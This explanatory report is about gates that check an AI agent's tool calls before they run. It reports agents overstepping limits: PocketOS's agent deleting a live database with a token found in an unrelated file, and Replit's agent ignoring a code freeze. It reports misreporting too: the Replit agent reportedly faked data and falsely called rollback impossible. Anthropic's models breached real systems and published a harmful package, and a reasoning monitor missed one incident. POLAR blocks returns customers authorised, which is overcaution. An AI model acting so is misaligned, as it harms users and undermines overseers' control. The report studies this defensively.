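| Live or test | The tag reads "staging" | 1 |
| In use now | A machine in the live cluster is writing to the volume | 4 |
| Shared or private | No owner on record | 3 |
| Backed up | The last backup is nine days old | 3 |
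| Protected against deletion | No | 1 |
| Public | No | 1 |

The class is max(2, 1, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1) = 4, so the deletion does not run. The average would have been about 2.1, which is close to "save a copy and go ahead".

The tag doesn't match the attached machine. Perhaps the team built the volume for staging, moved it to the live system in a hurry and forgot to change the tag. Whatever the explanation, the machine's activity is enough reason for the gate to stop the call. The gate can also report the mismatch so that someone corrects the tag.

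The missing owner gives class 3 because that is the highest class the ownership rule can give. If every unknown fact gave class 4, a single empty field would block any deletion, whatever the gate's other lookups returned.

Suppose the agent had chosen the other volume, `vol-58`. Its tag also reads "staging", no machine uses it, its owner is the engineer who gave the instruction, and a backup finished this morning. All these facts give class 1, so the base class applies. The gate saves a final copy and lets the deletion run. If the request for the list of attached machines had timed out, the gate would have had to assume that a live machine was attached and stop the deletion.

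The worst-case assumption works well for deletions because waiting usually does little harm, but it works less well when delay is dangerous. For example, a fault might cause a server to send thousands of wrong invoices and also make the server's state unreadable. If an agent needs to shut that server down, assigning the shutdown to class 4 would prolong the damage, so a rule for shutdowns might instead refer unknown cases to an on-call human.

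The gate should count a backup only if it would survive the proposed action, so a database field saying that a backup exists is not enough. Some providers store a volume's backups with the volume and delete them together. Those backups protect against a bad edit but not against deleting the volume. The PocketOS deletion shows why live data needs this check.

### Asking the server before the call

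The server that offers a tool can often look up the target's state more easily than the client can. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a Specification Enhancement Proposal for MCP, would let clients ask the server about a specific call before making it.

The proposal mainly addresses unnecessary prompts. A tool named `manage_files` that can both read and delete must carry the destructive annotation, so a client may interrupt the user even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, the check would work like this:

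1. The tool's entry in the server's list indicates that it supports the check.
2. The agent proposes a call, such as `manage_files` with the action "read".
3. The client sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server in a request called `tools/resolve`.
4. The server returns the tool's definition with annotations for this call alone, here read-only and non-destructive.
5. The client uses the new annotations to decide whether to prompt the user.

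The first draft returned only the annotations. Another developer, findleyr, warned that clients might end up making several checks before each call, and suggested combining them. The server now returns the tool's full definition, which later proposals could extend with the permissions or cost of a call. But the definition includes the inputs the tool accepts, and another reviewer, connor4312, pointed out that if these differed from the original, the arguments the client had just sent might no longer be valid.

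The file example depends only on the arguments, which a rule in the client could check locally. SamMorrowDrums also gives an example that depends on the target. GitHub's server needs broad permission to read private repositories but not public ones. The tool is the same in both cases, and a repository's name doesn't show whether it is private, but the server can look up the current setting and request the broad permission only when the agent needs it.

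The proposal's request isn't well suited to reporting that a database is live, because the reply uses the existing annotations, which have no field for "live", "shared" or "backed up". A server could mark deleting a scratch copy as non-destructive and deleting the live database as destructive, but the reply would not include the reason.

The proposal also allows clients to skip the check if they wouldn't have prompted the user anyway. SamMorrowDrums reasons that the ordinary annotations already describe the worst case, so a client that skips the check never underestimates the risk. This reasoning is sound as long as the server's reply can only lower the apparent risk. If servers began to use the reply for warnings, a client that skipped the check would miss them.

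A dishonest server can still misdescribe one call as easily as the whole tool. As with ordinary annotations, the client should let a reply remove a confirmation prompt only if it trusts the server, but a warning from any server is worth heeding.

The proposal found a sponsor and became an official draft on 4 February 2026. It was not among the accepted or final proposals in Model Context Protocol's index in late November. Under the protocol's rules, it would need a working prototype, a majority vote, and the support of a working group or, in exceptional cases, the core maintainers. The group that discusses annotations is an interest group, which can help set up a working group but can't sponsor a proposal.

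Servers can check their own targets without a change to the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *resolve*, part of the official Python library's documentation, describes functions that run before a tool's main body and can read the call's arguments and prompt the user for an answer. A server's author could use one to look up whether a database is live and request confirmation if it is. The check would run immediately before the deletion, inside the program that performs it. But the client's own gate wouldn't receive the result, so it couldn't combine it with the information it has about the rest of the session.

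### POLAR: a score for the way back

Kang and colleagues built POLAR, a gate that runs before each call and looks for a way to undo it. It combines fixed rules about tools with a record of the current state. Its score measures how recoverable an action is, so a low score corresponds to a high risk class.

A human expert writes the rules for each domain, such as an airline's booking system. Every tool that changes something belongs to one or more of five tiers:

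| Tier | What the rule claims | Score for one step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the action exactly | w | None in the airline domain |
| T2 | The same tool can reverse the action while a condition on the current state holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | Changing the bags on a reservation |
| T3 | A further action compensates at a stated cost | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights and paying the difference in price |
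| T4 | The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

The weight w, at most 1, represents the expert's confidence in the rule. The loss, at least 0 and less than 1, represents a cost such as a cancellation fee. Language models can draft rules for new tools, but POLAR does not use these drafts until a human approves them.

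The state record lists facts about the customers, reservations or orders. POLAR rebuilds it every turn from the system's database and the calls already run, not from the agent's description of the state. If the agent wrongly believes a reservation is still open, that error doesn't enter the record the gate uses.

When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backwards from the last one:

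1. For each call, it finds the rules that offer a way to undo it.
2. It checks any conditions against the state record and rejects rules that conflict.
3. It combines the remaining steps into possible recovery sequences.
4. It scores each sequence by its weakest step.
5. If no complete sequence scores at least 0.80, it refuses the calls and records which step caused the problem.

POLAR can allow or refuse the same calls depending on the state of the target. Suppose an agent wants to change the bags on a reservation and then its flights. The rule for bags has a weight of 0.99 and requires the reservation to be open. The rule for flights has a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, so it scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855. If the reservation is open, the sequence scores min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, and both calls run. If the reservation has closed, the bag step scores 0, so the whole sequence scores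 0 and POLAR refuses it.

The weakest-step score takes the lowest recoverability of any step, which has the same effect as the raising rule taking the highest risk class. Neither accounts for losses that add up across steps. Ten steps that each score 0.81 also score 0.81 together, although the customer might have to pay ten fees to reverse them. POLAR adds up the losses only to choose between recovery sequences that have already passed.

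The threshold is also less precise than it looks. The 979 recovery sequences that POLAR accepted in one set of runs had only four different scores:

| Score | Sequences | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 372 | Exact inverse |
| 0.990 | 291 | Reversal while a condition holds |
| 0.855 | 211 | Compensation at a lower cost |
| 0.810 | 105 | Compensation at a higher cost |

A threshold of 0.80 accepts all four groups, 0.85 excludes the costlier compensations, and 0.90 excludes all compensations. In effect, the threshold determines which of the expert's categories may run, and a score of 0.855 doesn't mean recovery succeeds 85.5% of the time.

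### What happened when six models used POLAR?

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Another language model played the customer. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each domain, with and without POLAR, and excluded those that ended in technical errors. The table gives the average reward without POLAR and then with it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

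| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

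POLAR raised reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models all improved on the airline tasks, while the two stronger ones got worse on both the airline and the retail tasks. Retail was POLAR's worst domain, where five of the six models got worse. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than any of these six, so POLAR may lower their reward too, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

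The excluded runs also make some of the gains uncertain. More than half of Gemini Flash-Lite's retail runs, for example, ended in errors. When only matched pairs in which both runs finished were compared, Qwen3 8B still gained 0.12 on the airline tasks (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.18). Gemini Flash-Lite's airline gain fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero, and Llama's small retail gain disappeared.

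The retail losses probably come from blocking calls that the customer wanted. POLAR's rules give returns and exchanges of delivered goods a score of 0 because they have effects outside the shop's system. POLAR blocked the return tool 150 times for gpt-oss-120B alone. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes has authorised the return and doesn't want to reverse it, so refusing it fails the task. POLAR scores only recoverability, not permission. It also has a version that asks the customer for confirmation, but there are no reliable results for that version.

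A higher reward doesn't show that POLAR prevented harm either. Reward measures whether the agent completed the task correctly. A refusal can raise the reward by stopping a wrong booking, even if that booking would have caused little loss. It can also lower the reward by stopping an irreversible call that the customer wanted. POLAR blocked 1,745 calls in total, but nobody independently judged which of them would have been harmful, so the test can't show how many of the blocks prevented harm.

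A gate that refuses nearly everything might have done as well on the airline tasks. A separate experiment with Qwen3 8B restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline domain has none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Removing only T2, the tier that checks conditions on the current state, also raised it by 0.087. Each version had its own baseline runs, and the differences are far too small to rank the versions. But these results provide no evidence that looking up the target's state improved performance.

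This is a weak test of target state in general, because T2's conditions were almost the only place where the state affected the score. The simulated airline has no test copy that an agent could confuse with the live system, and POLAR's rules don't mention backups. The experiment shows that software can rebuild a state record at every turn and use it in a decision, but it doesn't test whether facts such as "live" and "backed up" would help a gate avoid real losses.

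### Wrong tags and shared targets

A wrong tag is more dangerous than a missing one, because the worst-case rule protects against missing information but not false information. If `vol-31` had been untagged, the gate would have assumed that it might be live. But its tag reads "staging", so the rule for tags gave class 1, and only the attached machine showed that the tag was wrong.

Checking several sources helps only if they can be wrong independently. If the volume's name, tag and inventory entry all come from the same set-up script, they will still match even if the team has since moved the volume to the live system, so they count as one piece of evidence. The list of attached machines is more useful because it reflects what the system is doing now, but it can miss infrequent use, such as an archive that the accounts department opens once a year.

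If a firm has tagged only half of its volumes, the gate will raise the risk class of every deletion among the untagged half. Users may respond by adding the missing tags, as the firm needs, or by turning the gate off. They may also tag everything "test" to stop the prompts, which is worse than leaving the tags out. A firm can make this less likely by letting only administrators apply the "test" tag, or by keeping test systems in a separate account so that no single credential can reach both test and production systems.

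Even separate accounts can share a target. A staging website might read product pictures from the live site's storage to avoid copying them, or a small firm might keep test and real customers in the same database. Neither "test" nor "live" properly describes such a target, so the safe choice is the risk class for its most important user.

A target's own properties may also fail to show that something else depends on it. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an encryption key in the staging account. The key is tiny, its tag is correct and no machine is attached to it. But if the live backups are encrypted with it, deleting it makes them unreadable. The gate therefore has to check what depends on the target as well as the target itself. Many systems record only some of these dependencies, so the gate may be unable to confirm that nothing depends on a key. Under the worst-case rule, most key deletions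 would then go to a human, which seems reasonable because people rarely need to delete keys.

### When the state changes after the check

A lookup describes the target at one moment, and the call runs later. Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". The gap may last only milliseconds when a gate decides alone, but it can last much longer when a human has to approve the call:

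- At 14:00 the gate finds that no machine uses `vol-58`, and refers the deletion to an engineer because the backup is a week old.
- At 14:10 a colleague attaches the volume to a live server.
- At 14:20 the engineer reads the 14:00 report and approves the deletion.

The engineer made a sensible decision, but the target's state has since changed. Once the engineer approves, the gate should repeat the lookup and ask for approval again if anything important has changed. This shortens the gap between the lookup and the action from twenty minutes to a fraction of a second but doesn't eliminate it.

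To close it, the system has to combine the check and the action. Many databases can do this for a single record. If the shop gives each record a version number that goes up with every change, the agent can send this command:

`DELETE FROM carts WHERE id = 88 AND version = 17;`

If a customer has changed the cart since the check, the cart's version is now 18, and the command deletes nothing. Similarly, Git's `--force-with-lease` option lets a force-push replace a shared branch only if the branch still points to the commit the user expects. Waghmare and Sufi's reversing query for SQLite relied on the same idea.

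A condition protects only the facts it checks. The version of a cart or volume doesn't change when its backup expires, because the backup is stored elsewhere. A gate that relies on a backup therefore has to stop anyone from deleting that backup until the call finishes, or make a new one.

The agent's own calls can also change the target's state. Suppose it proposes two calls together, the first to delete old backups and the second to delete a volume. If the gate checks both before either runs, it finds that the volume has a backup and allows the deletion. The first call then removes that backup. Each call was acceptable in the state the gate checked, but together they permanently destroy the data. The gate therefore has to check the volume's state again after the first call runs, or check the two calls as a sequence.

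## What happens when a live target is taken for a test one?

Several publicised incidents show what can happen when nothing checks the target's state before a call runs. It can be hard to tell afterwards what the agent took the target to be and whether the loss was permanent, and early accounts were often wrong about one or the other.

### PocketOS: a staging task and a live volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with one request to its cloud provider, Railway.

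The most detailed account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging system when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
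4. It sent a `volumeDelete` command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs make requests. The API deleted the volume immediately.
5. The volume also contained its own backups, which disappeared with it.

The command specified exactly which volume to delete by its unique identifier, but the identifier doesn't show whether the volume is live. Railway lets customers separate production from staging, so looking up the volume's environment, or the service using it, would probably have revealed the mistake. Neither the agent nor the API made either check. Under the raising rule, a deletion that destroys a live volume and its backups together should not run at all. A token restricted to staging would have stopped the call without any lookup.

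Before it deleted anything, the agent had also crossed a boundary by using a token that belonged to a different task. One of the cases in Anthropic's incident log began the same way.

Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored a backup that was three months old. That Saturday, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

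Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the past few months of data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that Railway has recovered the database and that the customer is "back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Techzine's article closely follows Crane's early account and doesn't mention Railway's recovery, so it probably describes the situation before the data came back. The recovery is therefore better supported, though the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so.

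Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups in case of a disaster. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. PocketOS could not reverse the deletion itself, but Railway could, and for more than a day neither company knew this for certain. Even a complete recovery couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, during which customers could cancel them, but its API did not. A Railway employee explained this publicly in *Postgress volume lost*, a forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, and said that the documentation described API deletions as permanent. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions would have the same 48-hour delay.

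### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane and much of the press treated this reply as a confession.

A language model generates such a reply after the event, in response to a question that invites an admission. The reply can be accurate about events recorded in the session, for example that nobody had asked for a deletion, but it isn't a record of the process that produced the command. The rule it quotes forbids destructive Git commands, and deleting a volume through Railway's API isn't one, so the agent admitted to breaking a rule that, as worded, didn't cover what it had done.

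The agent was working on staging at the time, so it plausibly mistook the volume for a staging volume. But the only direct evidence for this is the agent's reply, so PocketOS is a probable but unproven case of mistaking a live target for a test one.

### Replit: a code freeze and a wrong answer about recovery

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database of business contacts even though its user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to freeze the code, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Lemkin had spent nine days building a web application with the agent and had asked it to build a front end for the database. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, named after Lemkin's company, adds that he had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and that the agent reportedly produced fake data and test results.

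There is no reliable account of what the agent took the database to be. When Lemkin questioned it, it replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware reported, but this reply is generated text too. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. According to Fortune (2025), his remedy included automatically separating development databases from production ones, which suggests that the agent had direct access to live data during development work. A gate that checked only the agent's environment might have returned "development" and classified the data as expendable.

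The clearest signal was the freeze, which prohibited the change whether or not the database was live. But Lemkin had given it only as an instruction in the conversation, and the software didn't enforce it. SaaStr also points out that Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so the agent could make changes even when users only wanted to discuss them.

The agent falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, on the grounds that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces a later post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes him recovering the data manually, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The accounts agree that the data was restored but disagree about who restored it and how.

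A likely reason for the wrong answer, according to SaaStr, is that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so it had no sound basis for saying whether recovery was possible. According to the documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback includes database changes. A false claim that data is gone can itself do harm, because a user who believes it may stop looking for a backup or overwrite what remains.

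### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Sometimes the operator gives the agent the wrong information about the target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) concerns exercises in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on a simulated network. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left access open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. In six runs, three models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

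The models treated their targets differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but it assumed the company was in scope and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 treated PyPI, the public registry of Python software, as part of the simulation. It published a harmful package there, which ran on 15 outside systems.
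- An internal research model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet, and that the machines it found belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It later recognised a real company and stopped.

Opus 4.7's error was therefore mostly about whether it had permission. It had correctly identified the target as live, so a "production" label would have added no new information. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

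In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had believed what the prompt told them. Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation in a reassessment published in September. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

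The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% and didn't address the question in 27%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias, since the copies had to answer a direct question and the original model did not. But that difference is hard to use as an explanation for the 72%, because in those actions the model did address the question and got it wrong.

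Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with the preceding results edited to look more like a real system. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at around 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of replays.

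The timing of a warning also mattered. A reminder to act only on the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This is a reason to check the target at each call instead of relying on a warning at the start of a long session. (Anthropic used other models to grade many of these results, and advises more caution about the absolute percentages than about the differences between conditions.)

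The research model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it seemed in July, when Anthropic cited it as a hopeful sign about newer models. When researchers replayed the session from the point where the model recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It did much better when Anthropic gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The exercise's original target had shut down automatically partway through, and the model used the command in every replay within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

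These experiments also support caution about the PocketOS "confession", because a model's account of the same events can depend on how the question is worded. When Anthropic paused Mythos 5's session and asked whether its actions might cause real harm, 13% of the model's answers acknowledged that they might. That rose to 27% when the question included a promise to keep the answer private.

Anthropic and Irregular had not properly tested whether the exercise machines could reach the internet, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has since added, which blocks a call before it runs if a test unexpectedly has internet access. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that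 the environment was simulated.

The effects were only partly reversible. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but it had already run. The affected organisations can replace their passwords and tokens but can't recall the private data, which in the Opus 4.7 case included several hundred rows from a live database.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further cases with milder effects. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unusually clear example of confusing a test target with a live one. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another test, which used randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide.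 It appears to have been producing example content, but the form was live. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes the company's assessment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and the police department's complaint that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip.

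### A television season, reportedly deleted by an agent

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

TV4 disputes the report that an AI agent deleted a show's entire edit. Its programme director first denied that an agent had acted independently, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. After an investigation, TV4 attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. It has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Nobody has reported what the agent's task was, or that it mistook the edit for test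 material.

The accounts do agree that the backup failed. The original edit appears to be permanently lost, and replacing it will take months. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* cites Aftonbladet's estimate that several hundred days of work are gone. The case is useful evidence about backups regardless of who deleted the files, but the uncertainty over who did makes it weak evidence about agents.

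### User error or a badly designed interface?

The dispute over responsibility has been sharpest in the PocketOS case. Crane blames both of his suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, but neither its instructions to the agent nor PocketOS's own project rules prevented the deletion. Railway's API gave no warning that the volume contained live data, and Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself. He also says he created a token for managing domains without any warning that it could delete production volumes. In his view, instructions to a model are only advice, so the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

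The case against PocketOS is that it left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere. In sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway user replied that customers should be fine as long as they don't leave a production key "in a random file". Railway's documentation also disclosed that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab adds that the API had always carried out any authenticated request, and that customers' automated scripts depend on this.

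The two sides also disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to one workspace, or to one project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". If he is right, a careful customer could have avoided the problem, but Railway had made it easy to choose a dangerous token.

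A simple warning about live data might not have helped, because the caller was a program, and an agent can answer a confirmation request itself. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a message to a human's phone.

The difference between Railway's dashboard and the interface that programs use is harder for the company to defend. Railway evidently decided that people delete volumes by mistake often enough to justify a 48-hour delay in the dashboard, but it left the delay out of the other interface. The agent reached the live volume because the token was stored carelessly, and nobody at PocketOS could cancel the deletion because there was no delay. PocketOS could have prevented the first failure and only Railway could have prevented the second, so both bear some responsibility.

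Abdelwahab overstates the effect of the new delay, though, when he claims that "this issue can't happen moving forward". The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion within 48 hours, and it doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites or leaks.

Replit can less easily blame its user, because it supplied the agent, the database and the connection between them. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* puts more emphasis on users who overestimate what coding agents can do. It is reasonable to warn users about this, but Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, and it's hard to see how he could have been clearer.

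In Anthropic's evaluations, the operators supplied false information and the models disregarded good evidence that it was false. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as though it alone were responsible. This is a sensible way to improve the test system, since isolating the machines would have prevented all the incidents, but it doesn't make the models' behaviour acceptable.

### The cases compared

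| Case | What the agent was asked to do | What it took the target to be | Signal of the true state | Missing check | Was the loss reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A routine task in staging | Probably a staging volume | The volume's environment and the service using it | A lookup before deletion; a token limited to staging | Yes, by Railway's account, but only after more than a day |
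| Replit, July 2025 | Build an application, then make no changes | Unknown | The freeze, and the real contacts in the database | An enforced freeze; separate development and live databases | Yes, although the agent said it was not |
| Anthropic's evaluations, disclosed July 2026 | Find secret information in a simulated network | Part of a simulation, or a real company that was in scope | Many tool results that pointed to real systems | A test of internet access; live monitoring; a stated scope | Partly; nobody can undo the disclosure of data |
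| *The Challenge Sverige*, reported October 2026 | Unknown, and TV4 denies that AI was responsible | Unknown | Unknown | A working backup | No, but the raw footage survived |

These cases can't show how often agents mistake live targets for test ones. Companies have little reason to announce a deletion they reversed within minutes, and journalists have little reason to report it. The AI Incident Database lists Replit and, in its *Railway API* entry, PocketOS, but it collects reported incidents and doesn't count the calls that went well. The television case might not be an example of this mistake.

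Even Anthropic's review, which counted its runs, doesn't provide a usable rate. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but the review missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and its total covers runs in which Claude might have had internet access, whether or not it did. To estimate how often a model mistakes a live system for a test one, researchers would need to know how many times it encountered a live system and recognised it correctly.

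## Who or what should judge, and how often is the judgement wrong?

Developers can assign a gate's decision to fixed rules, a separate model, the human user, or the agent that proposed the call. Each uses different information about the call, so each makes different mistakes.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The same request and command can have different effects in different projects, because `make` takes its instructions from a project file called the Makefile. In one project, the "clean" step deletes only the `build` folder, which the second half of the command recreates. In another, it deletes the source code and the Git history.

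| Judge | What it can go on | How it could go wrong here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The command's text, the paths in it and sometimes where a file came from | They give both projects the same answer |
| A separate model | The request, the command and whatever else the developer passes on | It has to guess unless it receives the Makefile or the effects |
| The user | The prompt on the screen, and anything they know or look up | They approve because the command looks like what they asked for |
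| The acting agent | Everything it has read in the session | It may never open the Makefile |

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so a developer can test it once and rely on it. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, a Claude Code rule that denies a command applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

But many things people want to forbid can't be written as such a rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in a project's CLAUDE.md file. An automated count suggested that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and a hand-labelled sample suggested a lower share. A permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the files contain.

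Users also write rules that are far too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every command and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python".

Waghmare and Sufi measured how much a fixed rule can catch and how often it interrupts an agent. They took 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks, τ²-bench and AgentDojo, and worked out where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, and they could link 29 of these to a particular action.

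| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no pause, out of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only for high-severity calls | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Pause for writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard, which also tracks whether the agent has read data that a later call could send out | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session guard caught all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the read/write rule, with only nine more pauses in harmless runs. But all 11 depend on the researchers' choice to count fetching a web page as sending data out. When they counted it as an ordinary read, the guard caught 18. They warn that catching all 29 doesn't mean the guard stops every attack, since they selected the cases and used runs from only one model. A replay also can't show what the agent or the user would have done after a pause.

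The last column shows that even the best rule would have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded. A person who receives that many requests is unlikely to read them all, so stopping the 29 caught actions would still depend on someone noticing that those requests were different.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with a separate model. Its first two tiers, which run without review, are harmless reads (plus whatever the user's own narrow rules allow) and edits inside the project folder. Everything else belongs to the third tier, where the classifier judges each call in up to two stages:

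1. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
2. If the filter flags the call, the classifier receives the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully, and makes the final decision.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
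| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. The second stage can only release calls that the first flagged, so it removes false alarms but adds misses. Here it cut false alarms to about a twentieth and roughly tripled misses.

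The 17% is 9 misses out of 52 actions, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to choose what the classifier should receive, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new cases. The tests used Sonnet 4.6, but the default classifier is now Sonnet 5, and Anthropic's August post gives no new figure for this set.

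Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous calls are rare. Suppose 10 calls in 10,000 are dangerous. At the published rates, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless calls, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to retry after a block. If a human had to review every block instead, they would soon learn that most were false alarms.

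Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misreading the user's consent rather than overlooking the danger. The set of real actions contained only nine misses, so "most" may mean as few as five. But if the pattern holds, a better detector of dangerous targets would prevent few of these errors. Labeling a database as live helps only if the classifier also requires more explicit consent for actions on live databases.

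Anthropic judges the 17% by comparing auto mode with what it replaces. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends human review for changes to critical infrastructure.

### The cost of hiding tool results

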